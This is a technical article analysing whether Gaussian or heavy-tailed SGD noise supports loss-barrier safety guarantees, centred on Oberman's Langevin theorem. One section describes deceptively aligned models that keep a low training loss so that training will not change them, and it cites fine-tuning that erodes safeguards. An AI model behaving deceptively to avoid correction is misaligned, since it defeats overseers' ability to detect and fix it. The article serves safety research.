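# Heavy-tailed gradient noise and safety guarantees based on loss barriers

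## Gradient noise, loss barriers and exit times

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A program measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data (the loss, written L), finds the direction in parameter space in which the loss falls fastest, and moves the parameters a small step that way. Each step normally uses only a small random sample of the data, so its direction is partly random. Some arguments in AI safety depend on this randomness being mild. According to these arguments, training will almost never move from a region of parameter space where the model behaves well to one where it behaves dangerously, because the loss rises on the way. *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics* (Oberman, 2026) proves a bound of this kind. All of these arguments rely on probability theory to determine how long noisy training stays on the safe side of a rise in the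 loss, and how that time depends on the noise.

A basin is the set of parameters from which noiseless gradient descent leads to the same minimum, so training without noise never leaves the basin it starts in. The barrier height, ΔL, is the least that the loss must rise along a continuous path out of the basin. If the loss is pictured as the height of a landscape, this is the climb to the lowest pass out of the valley. The basin width, r, is the distance from the minimum to the nearest edge of the basin. The exit time is the number of steps, or the length of model time, before training first leaves the basin.

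### How learning rate and batch size set the noise

The standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeats one update:

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ − η (∇L(Xₜ) + ξₜ)

Here Xₜ is the list of all parameters after t steps, ∇L(Xₜ) is the gradient of the loss on the whole training set, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. The last term, ξₜ, is the gradient noise, which is the difference between the gradient on the minibatch (the few examples drawn for that step) and the gradient on the whole training set. The noise averages to zero. If the gradient of a single example has variance s² in each direction, averaging over a minibatch of B examples reduces the variance to about s²/B.

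The descent adds up from step to step, while the noise partly cancels. *Physics-Guided Policy Optimization with Self-Distillation* (2026) counts 1/η steps as one unit of model time. Over one such unit the gradient terms move the parameters by about ∇L, whatever the learning rate. Each noise term contributes a variance of η²s²/B, and 1/η of them together contribute

σ² = ηs²/B

The number σ is the noise level of training. Halving the learning rate halves σ², and so does doubling the batch size. Experiments in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) support this, since scaling the learning rate and the batch size together left training roughly unchanged. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the rule holds only within a limited range.

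For small steps, a continuous process can stand in for the update:

dX = −∇L(X) dt + σ dW

This is Langevin dynamics. The first term is plain gradient descent. In the second, W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments are independent and Gaussian. The usual reason for choosing Gaussian noise is the central limit theorem. A minibatch gradient is an average of many independent draws, and such an average is close to Gaussian when the draws have finite variance. The equation also makes the noise equally strong in every direction and at every point. Monmarché (2026), in *Free energy Wasserstein gradient flow and their particle counterparts*, reasonably describes such constant Gaussian noise as a toy model of the randomness in stochastic gradient methods.

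### Why crossing a barrier takes exponentially long

When σ is small, the mean exit time of Langevin dynamics is

E[τ] ≈ A exp(2ΔL/σ²)

Physicists call this the Arrhenius law when they leave the factor A unspecified, and the Kramers or Eyring–Kramers law when they specify it. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) traces the formula from nineteenth-century chemistry, where it gave reaction rates, to a full proof in 2004. In one dimension, A equals 2π divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures at the minimum and at the pass. The basin's width affects the mean exit time only through A. Doubling the width of a one-dimensional basin while keeping its height fixed reduces both curvatures to a quarter, so the mean exit time quadruples and the exponent stays the same.

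When a process driven by Gaussian noise leaves a basin, it does so through a long run of modest pushes against the slope, because one large push is far rarer than many small ones. A single Gaussian draw exceeds ten standard deviations about once in 10²³ tries. Ten draws in a row that each exceed one standard deviation also add up to more than ten, and this happens about once in 10⁸ tries.

Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, turns this observation into a formula. Pushes at different moments are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the probability that the process follows a given path φ is roughly

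exp( −(1/2σ²) ∫ |φ′ + ∇L|² dt )

The integrand is the square of the push that the noise must supply at each moment beyond what the gradient does. Berglund connects this to the barrier by rewriting |φ′ + ∇L|² as |φ′ − ∇L|² + 4φ′·∇L. The last term integrates to four times the rise in loss along the path, and the other term cannot be negative, so every path to the pass has an exponent of at least 2ΔL/σ². The path with the smallest exponent climbs at exactly the speed at which gradient descent would come down. Moving faster increases the exponent, which is about r²/(2σ²T) for covering the distance r in a short time T and grows without limit as T shrinks.

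Freidlin and Wentzell built a general theory on this calculation around 1970. It also covers systems whose drift is not the slope of any landscape, and noise that varies with place and direction. In such systems the quasi-potential, which is the least action of any path from the minimum to a given point, replaces the barrier height. Berglund's sketch of the proof divides time into equal windows. In each window the process has the same tiny probability p of getting out, and if it fails it slides back towards the minimum and starts afresh, so the mean wait is 1/p windows. The chance of an exit during a run much shorter than the mean exit time is therefore proportional to the run's length. The theory gives only the exponent. The factor A, as Yan notes, needs separate work, and at moderate noise it is usually the main source of error.

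A worked example shows how steep the law is. If 2ΔL/σ² is 10, the exponential factor is about 22,000. Halving the learning rate halves σ², which doubles the exponent to 20 and raises the factor to about 490 million. Let A be one unit of model time and let η be 0.001, so that a unit is 1,000 steps. A run of a million steps then has about a 4 per cent chance of leaving the basin. At η = 0.0005, the chance over the same number of steps is about one in a million.

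That sensitivity makes barriers attractive for safety, because a developer who could establish even a modest barrier could make the exit time enormous by lowering the learning rate. It is also a problem for optimisation, since a poor minimum behind a high barrier can trap SGD for extremely long times. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that on a certain class of landscapes, SGD with a small fixed learning rate needs a number of steps exponential in the number of parameters to find the best minimum, while a schedule that starts high and decays needs only polynomially many. Decaying schedules are standard in deep learning, so a safety guarantee based on the final learning rate may fail because SGD could have easily crossed the barrier earlier in training, when the rate was higher.

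*The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds with matching exponents on the convergence time of SGD itself, which moves in discrete steps. In the simplest Gaussian case, the exponent is again 2ΔL/σ² in the notation used here. The paper also reports simulations of SGD on a two-dimensional test function with three minima, with 500 runs at each learning rate, all starting near the middle minimum. The logarithm of the number of steps to the lowest minimum rose linearly with 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one. Some runs first entered the third basin, on the far side from the lowest minimum, and the time they took to get back out dominated the average. The noise in these simulations was Gaussian by construction, so they test the formula but not whether real gradient noise fits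 it.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studies a setting somewhat closer to real training, a linear network of 170 parameters trained with minibatch noise. The network reached the best solution in about 10 epochs (passes through the data) from a random start, but when started inside a poorer basin, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then left abruptly. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time was very nearly linear in B/η, as the law predicts (R² = 0.991).

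The slope of Ersoy and Wiesner's fit implied an effective barrier of 0.15, but the lowest pass in the landscape was only about 0.003 high. They attributed the gap to the many other directions in parameter space. However, corrections of that kind belong mostly in the factor A, and the slope also absorbs the unknown variance s². The experiment supports the dependence on learning rate, but it does not justify calculating an exit time from a measured barrier, as a safety argument would need to do.

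Two further departures from the ideal model can shorten the exit time. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) finds that the continuous-time formula underestimates the escape rate when the learning rate is not very small. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019) apply Freidlin–Wentzell theory to SGD in *Quasi–potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* and show that noise that is stronger in some directions than in others can speed up escape. Neither departure changes the exponential form of the law, but a change in the tails of the noise can.

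### Heavy tails and the tail index

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly the probability of large values falls off. Azizian and colleagues assume sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that large values are at most about as common as under some Gaussian. A distribution is heavy-tailed, in the sense used from here on, if the probability of a value larger than x falls like a power of x:

P(|ξ| > x) ∝ x^(−α) for large x

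The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Each tenfold increase in x divides the probability by 10^α, however large x is. Under a Gaussian, the divisor grows very quickly as x increases. The table uses the median size of the noise as its typical scale and applies the power law exactly from that point up.

| Noise | Variance | Exceeds 10 times the median size | Exceeds 100 times the median size |
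|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | finite | 1 in 65 billion | less than 1 in 10⁹⁸⁹ |
| Power law, α = 4 | finite | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| Power law, α = 2.5 | finite | 1 in 630 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | infinite | 1 in 63 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | infinite | 1 in 32 | 1 in 500 |

In a training run of a million steps, power-law noise with α = 4 would produce about fifty values at least ten times the median size, while Gaussian noise would almost certainly produce none. With such heavy tails, the argument that the process must climb the barrier no longer holds, and the exit time may grow only as a power of 1/η, as *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) derives. Ozgul and colleagues, whose proofs use Gaussian noise, expect their results to hold for any noise with "decaying tails". That condition is too weak to guarantee an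 exponential exit time, because power-law tails also decay.

When α is below 2, the noise has infinite variance. The average of the squared noise never settles as the sample grows, because occasionally a single new value outweighs all the earlier ones. There is no finite σ, and the usual central limit theorem fails. Suitably rescaled averages of such draws approach an α-stable distribution. The sum of n independent draws from an α-stable distribution has the same shape as a single draw, stretched by a factor of n^(1/α). These distributions have power-law tails for every α below 2, and α = 2 gives the Gaussian. Larger minibatches therefore reduce heavy-tailed noise less than they reduce noise with finite variance. With α = 1.5, averaging over 100 examples shrinks the typical noise by a factor of about 4.6, compared with 10 when the variance is finite.

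When the tail index α is above 2, the tail still follows a power law but the variance is finite, so σ exists and the central limit theorem applies. No α-stable distribution has such a tail, so a researcher who fits one to the data will report an index of at most 2 even if the true index is 3. Langevin dynamics can describe the ordinary jitter of the parameters around a minimum quite well. It can still be badly wrong about exits, because they depend on the rarest pushes, and averaging makes these less likely but leaves a power-law tail. Suppose the noise of a single example has α = 3. A very large value of the average over 100 examples then nearly always comes from one extreme example. Such a value is 10,000 times less likely for the average than for a single example, but its probability falls with size by the same power. A measurement of finite variance therefore rules out α-stable noise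 with α below 2, but is not enough to show that the Kramers law holds.

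## A safety guarantee built on Gaussian training noise

Oberman's July 2026 paper turns the barrier argument into a theorem. Let F be the failure region, a set of parameters whose behaviour the developers want to avoid. The theorem bounds P(Xₜ ∈ F), the probability that the parameters are in F at time t. Under its assumptions, this probability eventually falls to at most twice its long-run value, which is exponentially small in the number of parameters, d. The paper was motivated by *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which makes a safety case for a predictor without goals of its own.

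Training follows Langevin dynamics in continuous time, with Gaussian noise that is isotropic (equally strong in every direction) and has the same level σ everywhere. The loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some positive number m in every direction and at every point. The curvature never exceeds a larger number, Λ. The loss at every point of F exceeds the minimum by at least ψ, the energy gap.

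A strongly convex loss has only one minimum and no saddle points. The failure region F therefore lies on the side of the same valley as the minimum, and the only barrier is the rise in loss from the minimum to F.

### The long-run mass of the failure region

Over time, Langevin dynamics converges to the Gibbs measure G, whose density is proportional to exp(−2L/σ²). The gradient moves probability toward lower loss while the noise spreads it back toward higher loss, and with this density the two flows cancel at every point. The cancellation depends on the noise being Gaussian, isotropic and equally strong everywhere.

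A simple bound shows why G(F) can be small:

G(F) ≤ vol(F) · (Λ/πσ²)^(d/2) · exp(−2ψ/σ²)

The last factor comes from the energy gap and has the same form as the exponential in the Kramers law. The rest of the expression compares the volume of F with the volume over which the noise spreads the parameters. If F is half as wide as that spread in each of 100 directions, this part is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or one in 10³⁰. Oberman calls this effect volume spreading and writes the resulting bound as K exp(−Ad/2), where K and A are positive constants.

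Volume spreading makes any region of small volume improbable, whether or not the region is dangerous. This includes the immediate surroundings of the minimum. For a quadratic loss in 100 dimensions, G assigns a probability of less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to the points within half the typical distance from the minimum. But if the failure region consists of everything beyond a given plane, adding dimensions doesn't make it less probable.

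When the noise is small, the energy gap gives a separate bound:

G(F) ≤ exp( −(2mψ/Λσ²) · (1 − √(dΛσ²/4mψ))² )

The guarantee applies only if the gap ψ is greater than (Λ/m) · dσ²/4. For a quadratic loss, the noise keeps the loss an average of dσ²/4 above its minimum. The gap must exceed that height by a factor of Λ/m, the condition number, which can be a severe requirement. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, measured condition numbers of 10⁵ to 10⁶ on problems where the popular optimiser Adam got stuck, even after allowing for Adam's rescaling of the parameters. At such values, the gap would have to be at least 100,000 times that height, and the exponent 2ψ/σ² would shrink by the same factor.

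Both bounds also depend on the noise being isotropic, which real minibatch noise is not. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, compared noise and curvature in the fully connected layers of several networks. Within a layer, the noise variance rose as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. For a quadratic loss whose noise is aligned with its curvature, a climb of ψ in direction i has the exponent 2ψ/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the noise level in that direction. A direction with 100 times the curvature of another would then have between 100 and 10,000 times the noise variance. The same energy gap would give an exponent smaller by that factor, so a gap protects least in the steepest directions, where gaps are easiest to find.

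Anisotropic noise changes the long-run distribution in other settings too. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) studies a related sampling method that reaches exactly the intended distribution under isotropic noise of any strength, and finds that anisotropic minibatch noise shifts it away from that distribution. Noise also affects which parts of the landscape training visits. In the experiments of *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), the largest curvature settled well below 2/η under minibatch training, but gradient descent with injected isotropic noise did not reproduce this. A developer who computed G from the loss and a single measured σ would probably get the wrong answer, even if the noise had no heavy tails.

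### Relaxation and the burn-in time

A real run stops after a finite time, so Oberman next bounds how far the distribution of Xₜ can still be from G. Let u be the density of Xₜ divided by the density of G, so that u equals 1 everywhere once training has reached its long-run distribution. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (u − 1)², weighted by G, and χ₀² is its value at the start of training.

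Under Langevin dynamics, the divergence falls at a rate of σ² times the average squared slope of u, because Brownian motion moves probability only between neighbouring points, which flattens u wherever it is steep. The calculation does not carry over to a process with jumps, which also moves probability between distant points. Under strong convexity, the average squared slope is at least 2m/σ² times the divergence, by an inequality due to Brascamp and Lieb. The noise level cancels, so the divergence shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2mt). Therefore m is a lower bound on the spectral gap, the rate at which the most persistent difference from G fades.

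A small average difference between two distributions limits the difference in the probability that they give to any one set. This yields the main theorem:

P(Xₜ ∈ F) ≤ G(F) + √(χ₀² G(F)) · exp(−mt)

The formula contains no information about the shape of F, and it holds for every region with the same long-run mass. The second term drops to the size of the first after the burn-in time:

t = (1/2m) · log(χ₀² / G(F))

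After the burn-in, P(Xₜ ∈ F) is at most 2G(F). The burn-in is longer for a rarer failure region, because the influence of the starting point has to fade further. When G(F) is about exp(−Ad/2), the burn-in includes a term Ad/4m, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

A developer who accepts a larger probability does not need to wait for the full burn-in, but the bound can still be useless for a very long time. Suppose the loss is quadratic with m = 1 and a billion parameters, and training starts from a Gaussian centred on the minimum with half the long-run variance. Then χ₀² is about exp(0.144d); if the starting distribution were too wide, χ₀² would be infinite. If A is 0.3, G(F) is small enough to outweigh χ₀², and the bound is extremely strong from the first step. If A is 0.1, the bound stays above 1 for about 47 million units of model time, which is 47 billion steps at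 η = 0.001. The guarantee therefore depends on constants that nobody has measured for a large network.

Large networks also lack a clear positive m. Podorozhny notes that networks with more parameters than their data can determine have a large cluster of curvatures indistinguishable from zero. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the distribution of curvatures for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and found large negative values, so the loss was not convex there. They call the result only indicative because they did not know exactly how OpenAI had trained the model or on what data. Even if the loss were convex, many nearly flat directions would make the burn-in very long, because it grows as 1/m.

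### A ceiling that holds from the start

Oberman has another bound that needs no burn-in. If the starting density is nowhere more than M times the density of G, then

P(Xₜ ∈ F) ≤ M · G(F) at every time t

The starting distribution is at most M times G everywhere, and the dynamics moves both forward by the same rule. Because G does not change, the distribution of Xₜ also stays at most M times G. Oberman derives the result from the maximum principle, according to which diffusion cannot raise the highest value of u. The only property of the noise that this step uses is that it leaves G unchanged.

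M can be too large for the ceiling to be useful. For the Gaussian start with half the long-run variance, M is 2^(d/2), so the ceiling is useful only if A is greater than log 2, or about 0.69. If training starts from one known set of parameters, as fine-tuning does, M is infinite. The ceiling is therefore strongest for runs that start close to their long-run distribution, which ordinary training runs do not.

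### A path that runs through the failure region

Oberman uses a one-parameter example to show that the burn-in is a real effect. The loss is L = x²/2 and σ² is 2, so G is the standard normal distribution and m is 1. The failure region is the interval from 4 to 6. Its long-run mass is about 3 in 100,000, and its energy gap is 8, the loss at x = 4.

Training starts at x = 10. At time t, the parameter has a normal distribution with mean 10e⁻ᵗ and variance 1 − e⁻²ᵗ. At t = log 2, or about 0.69, the mean is 5 and the variance is 3/4. The probability that the parameter lies between 4 and 6 is then about three quarters, roughly 24,000 times the long-run probability for the same interval.

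The noise plays almost no part in this. The loss starts at 50, far above anything in the failure region F, and the gradient carries the parameter down through F on its way to the minimum. An energy gap makes F hard to reach from below but does not block a path from above. Since training normally starts at a high loss, a small long-run mass on F is no evidence that the intermediate models were safe.

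The main theorem remains correct in this example because it gives no useful bound so early. χ₀² is infinite when the process starts at a single point, but the theorem can be applied from slightly later, once the noise has spread the distribution. It then guarantees that the probability is at most twice its long-run value from about t = 7.5 onward. The true probability falls to that level by about t = 4, so the guaranteed time is less than twice the actual time.

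In high dimensions, the outcome depends on where F lies. For a quadratic loss with equal curvature in all directions, G concentrates on a thin shell around the minimum, and Oberman analyzes failure regions in different positions relative to that shell. He uses a local relaxation rate, which measures how quickly the dynamics stop depending on whether they started in F. This rate can replace m in the exponent of the main theorem, and because it is never less than m, the replacement can only shorten the burn-in.

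For a ball around the minimum, well inside the shell, the rate is 2m and the burn-in halves. For a ball far outside the shell, the rate is strictly m, but the slow part of the relaxation has so little weight that the rate is effectively 2m for a long time. Neither the rate nor the burn-in improves for a slice of the shell itself, because parameters can enter it by moving along the shell without any change in the loss, so the energy gap between the slice and the minimum does not keep them out.

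The temporary rise in probability for such a slice can be enormous. Suppose that the starting distribution is a round Gaussian with variance σ₀² in each direction. If its spread passes through the radius R of the slice on the way to equilibrium, the probability of the slice can grow by a factor of

exp( (d/2)(v − 1 − log v) ), where v = R²/(dσ₀²)

With 1,000 parameters and v = 2, this factor is more than 10⁶⁶. The final probability can still be small, because the starting probability can be even smaller than the reciprocal of this factor. When all the curvatures are equal, the cloud of possible parameters stays round, and the probability of the slice can never exceed the slice's share of all directions. This protection weakens quickly when the curvatures differ. Even for a well-chosen start, Oberman's limit rises by a factor of up to (Λ/m)^(d/2), and it remains useful only for slices with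 an angular radius below arcsin(√(m/Λ)). At a condition number of 100, the radius must be less than six degrees.

### Being inside the region, entering it and leaving the basin

Oberman's theorems concern occupancy, the probability that the model is in F at a given time. This is the right quantity for a developer who trains a model and then deploys the last version. But if an unsafe model could do harm during training, or could protect itself from further changes, the developer needs the probability that training ever enters F.

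In the one-parameter example, the probability of ever entering the failure region can be much higher than the probability of being there at any given time. A parameter that starts at x = 10 is certain to enter the region, which runs from 4 to 6, because Langevin paths are continuous, but the probability of finding it there never rises much above three quarters. If it starts at the minimum instead, that probability is at most 3 in 100,000 at any given time, but the parameter first reaches x = 4 after about 2,000 units of model time on average, or about two million steps at η = 0.001. A run of this length has roughly a 60 per cent chance of entering the region, and it spends only about 60 steps there on average.

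An occupancy bound also gives an entry bound. After the burn-in, the chance of being in F at one or more of N steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is at most 2N·G(F). If G(F) is really as small as 10⁻³⁰, this bound is only 2 × 10⁻²⁴ for a million steps. But a bound for the whole run must also cover the burn-in steps, and the theorem may give no bound for them.

Counting steps also requires a discrete-time version of the theorem. Oberman provides one for Langevin Monte Carlo, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to each step of ordinary gradient descent. After j steps, the bound is G(F) + ε√G(F), where ε² is an upper limit on the chi-squared divergence of the distribution at that step from G. Because the steps are finite, the long-run distribution differs slightly from G, so ε does not shrink to zero. If G(F) is 10⁻³⁰ and ε is 0.1, the square-root term raises the bound to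 about 10⁻¹⁶. The ceiling M·G(F) does not hold for this algorithm because its steps do not leave G exactly unchanged. It does hold for a variant that accepts or rejects each step to preserve G, though nobody trains large networks that way.

Other researchers have studied entry times directly, but mostly to show that training reaches a desirable region quickly. *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) gives an upper bound on how long noisy training takes to first reach a chosen set. *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Chen, Du and Tong, 2019) tightens such bounds for points where the gradient vanishes, and shows that under suitable conditions the time need not grow with the number of parameters. A safety argument needs a lower bound on the time to reach a dangerous region, which these results do not supply.

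For training that starts in a safe basin, the exit time is how long it takes to cross the basin's boundary, which it must do before it can enter a failure region in another basin. Unlike Oberman's relaxation bound, an exit-time argument doesn't require convergence to G, which is slow when a high barrier separates the basins. Oberman's theorem extends to some non-convex losses, with a smaller spectral gap in place of m. If bumps with a total range of h are added to a strongly convex loss, the proof still guarantees a gap of m·exp(−2h/σ²). With 2h/σ² = 20, the guaranteed burn-in is about 490 million times longer than without the bumps. A barrier that keeps training out of F for the whole run can therefore make Oberman's theorem useless, and the exit time is then the better basis for a guarantee.

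### Unsafe models with a low loss

The energy gap depends on unsafe models doing worse on the training objective, and Oberman acknowledges that a deceptive model may not. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a deceptively aligned model, which has a goal of its own and performs well in training so that the training process will not change it. It is likely to stop performing well once doing so no longer serves its goal. Throughout training, its loss can be as low as an honest model's, in which case ψ is zero.

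With ψ = 0, the factor exp(−2ψ/σ²) equals 1 and only the volume of F can make G(F) small. For two regions with the same constant loss, the ratio of their long-run probabilities equals the ratio of their volumes. No choice of learning rate or batch size changes that ratio, so a developer cannot improve safety by reducing the noise. The guarantee then amounts to a claim that deceptive models occupy a tiny share of the low-loss parameters. That may be true, but it needs evidence from outside the theory of Langevin dynamics.

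In some cases, the unsafe models have the lowest loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on narrow sets of harmful examples, such as risky financial advice, and tested them on unrelated questions. In most cases, the lower the training loss fell, the more misaligned the answers were. They also varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a different minimum with the same loss and better behaviour, but no run found one. Here the minimum lies in the failure region, so a theorem that training ends near the minimum predicts failure. This is an extreme case, because developers do not normally train on harmful advice deliberately, but it shows that the sign of the energy gap depends on the training data.

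Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, offer evidence on the size of the gap when the objective does not measure safety. They randomly changed the parameters of a model with about seven billion parameters, and concluded with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of directions left its safety score intact at the size of change they tested. However, ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful data destroyed the model's safeguards while its scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. The experiments measured test scores, not training loss, so they give no value for ψ. But an objective that rewarded only those three abilities would hardly distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one.

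A developer can create an energy gap by adding a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the loss. The penalty raises the loss only where training detects that behaviour, and a deceptive model behaves safely whenever it predicts detection.

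## How large jumps change the exit time

The Kramers law and Oberman's relaxation bound both depend on continuous paths, which must climb the barrier to leave a basin. A process with jumps can land on the far side of a barrier without visiting the points in between, and the barrier's height then has little effect on the exit time.

### Leaving a basin in one jump

Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, study a single parameter that follows the gradient under Lévy noise:

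dX = −L′(X) dt + ε dZ

Here Z is a symmetric α-stable Lévy process with α below 2, and the noise scale ε multiplies the size of every jump. On average, Z has |y|^(−1−α) dy jumps of size between y and y + dy per unit of model time. Large jumps are therefore much rarer than small ones, but the rate falls only as a power of the size. The minimum is at 0, and the basin is the interval (−a, b).

Suppose the parameter sits at the minimum. It leaves on the right if Z makes a jump larger than b/ε. The rate of such jumps is the integral of y^(−1−α) from b/ε to infinity, which is (1/α)(ε/b)^α. The left edge contributes (1/α)(ε/a)^α in the same way. The mean exit time is one divided by the total rate:

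E[τ] ≈ α ε^(−α) / (a^(−α) + b^(−α))

In the Lévy law, the mean exit time depends on the landscape only through the distances to the two edges. Doubling the width multiplies the mean exit time by 2^α, or about 2.8 when α is 1.5. Under Gaussian noise, where the Kramers law applies, doubling the width at a fixed barrier height multiplies it by 4, so the two laws depend on width in fairly similar ways. However, the exponent of the Kramers law includes the barrier height, which does not appear in the Lévy law.

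With α = 1.5 and a = b = 1, the mean exit time is about 24 time units at ε = 0.1 and 67 at ε = 0.05, so halving the noise scale multiplies the exit time by 2.8. Under Gaussian noise, halving σ raises the exponential factor in the mean exit time to the fourth power. For a barrier of height 0.5, that factor is about 3 × 10⁴³ at σ = 0.1 and 5 × 10¹⁷³ at σ = 0.05.

The calculation assumes that the parameter is near the minimum whenever a large jump arrives. To justify this, Imkeller and Pavlyukevich split the noise into jumps that move the parameter by more than √ε and a remainder that includes any Brownian component. When ε is small, the remainder barely moves the parameter off the path of noiseless gradient descent. The average time between large jumps grows as ε^(−α/2), while gradient descent takes only a time of order log(1/ε) to return close to the minimum, so it has nearly always returned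 before the next large jump. In the example with ε = 0.1, a jump longer than 0.32 arrives every 4.2 time units on average. About one in 5.6 of these jumps is long enough to leave the basin, which gives the average exit time of 24 units. Each large jump has the same chance of leaving the basin regardless of earlier jumps, so the exit time has an exponential distribution, as it does under Gaussian noise.

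The shape of the loss still affects the error terms, which vanish only as ε goes to zero and are noticeable at ε = 0.1. In a quadratic basin with a curvature of 1, jumps shorter than 0.32 keep the parameter at a typical distance of 0.19 from the minimum, so the true mean exit time is probably a little below 24.

*Peculiarities of escape kinetics in the presence of athermal noises* (Capała, Dybiec and Gudowska-Nowak, 2019) tests the law by simulating landscapes with two wells and comparing the crossing rates in each direction. In a smooth landscape, with wells of nearly equal width but depths of 8.5 and 7.5, the ratio of the two rates was close to the one predicted from the widths for every α tested below 2. In a landscape made of straight slopes, with minima 0.25 and 0.75 from the barrier, the prediction held only for α below about 1.3. For larger α, ordinary-sized noise contributes more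 to the crossings, and the parameter recrosses the barrier more often.

Barrier height did affect the exit time when Capała and colleagues made the wells about 80,000 units deep. The slopes were so steep that the gradient pulled the parameter back by more than the distance to the barrier in a single time step. To escape, a jump had to offset this pull as well as cover the distance to the barrier. A developer could hardly use this effect, because in a quadratic basin the same condition means a curvature of about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and gradient descent itself becomes unstable at that curvature.

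The law also applies only to weak noise. The simulation study *Barrier crossing driven by Levy noise* extends to intermediate and strong noise, where it finds an optimum in α for the escape time, so heavier tails do not always mean a faster exit.

Jumps also change where the process exits. Under Gaussian noise, it nearly always exits over the lowest barrier. Under Lévy noise, the probabilities of exit across the edges at distances a and b are proportional to a^(−α) and b^(−α). If one edge is twice as far away as the other and α is 1.5, about 26 per cent of exits cross the farther edge, even if the barrier there is much higher. Jumps also tend to overshoot. Of those that cross an edge at distance r, a fraction 2^(−α), or 35 per cent for the same α, go beyond 2r. A developer who checked only the basins next to a safe one could therefore miss some of the places where training may land.

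### From Lévy noise to SGD

Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019), in *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, applied these results to training. They modelled each coordinate of the gradient noise as an independent α-stable variable with the same α and the same scale everywhere. One step of SGD adds η times such a draw. Over a unit of model time, 1/η draws add up, and their sum is η^(−1/α) times as wide as a single draw. The noise scale is therefore

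ε ∝ η · η^(−1/α) = η^((α−1)/α)

Putting this into the exit law gives an exit time that scales as η^(−(α−1)) in model time. Each unit of model time takes 1/η steps, so the number of steps scales as η^(−α). With α = 1.5, halving the learning rate multiplies the exit time by 1.4 in model time and 2.8 in steps.

Şimşekli and colleagues wanted to explain why SGD seems to settle in wide minima, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data. They inferred that SGD quickly escapes from narrow minima, however deep, and stays longer in wide ones. If one of two basins is twice as wide as the other, the theory predicts that SGD eventually spends 2^α times as long in the wider one. The deeper basin is instead more probable under the Gibbs measure, by a factor exponential in the difference in loss. Under the heavy-tailed model, a difference in loss between a safe basin and an unsafe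 one would no longer make the unsafe basin exponentially improbable.

Şimşekli and colleagues report that when noise in many dimensions is a sum of Lévy processes with different tail indices, the smallest index, which corresponds to the heaviest tail, determines the exit time at low noise. Light tails in most directions therefore give little protection if a few directions have heavy ones.

Exit-time results for a continuous-time process need a separate proof for SGD, because a process that moves in finite steps may leave a basin at a different rate. *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2019) compares the two processes under noise with both a Gaussian and an α-stable part. Its theorem bounds the probability that the discrete process stays in a ball around the minimum for K steps. The lower bound is the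 probability that the continuous process stays in a slightly smaller ball for time t = Kη, where η is the step size, minus an error term. The upper bound is the probability that it stays in a slightly larger ball for the same time, plus an error term.

The theorem holds only if the learning rate η is small enough, and the condition becomes stricter as the time horizon t grows. For long horizons, doubling t requires a learning rate at least seven times smaller. The largest permitted η also falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the number of parameters, so it is far too small to be practical for a large network. Lowering the noise scale ε also makes the condition stricter. In SGD, a lower learning rate reduces ε, which tightens the condition again and lengthens the exit time that the horizon has to cover.

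Two other assumptions are also restrictive. The noise must include a Gaussian part, and the gradient must grow more slowly than the distance from the minimum, which rules out a loss that is quadratic everywhere. The proof also requires α to be above 1.

Nguyen and colleagues say that the error term vanishes as η goes to zero, but this is true only for a fixed number of steps. For a fixed model time t, one part remains because it accounts for the chance that the continuous process makes a jump longer than the difference between the two balls' radii. If this difference is a tenth of the radius and α is 1.5, about 30 such jumps occur on average before exit, so the bound is useless for time horizons as long as the mean exit time. The theorem therefore supports the Lévy law for early exits but does not establish whether the law holds for the mean exit time.

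The experiments in the same paper are consistent with the theorem but do not test the exit law. On a quadratic loss, Nguyen and colleagues treated the average exit time at a learning rate of η = 10⁻¹⁰ as exact and found that the error at larger learning rates grew with η. The error also grew with η in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, where the only noise came from minibatches of ten examples, and it grew faster in larger networks. For these networks, they measured exit time as how long training took to move a distance of 1 from its starting point, which does not require crossing a barrier. Gaussian noise would also produce a discretisation error that grows with η.

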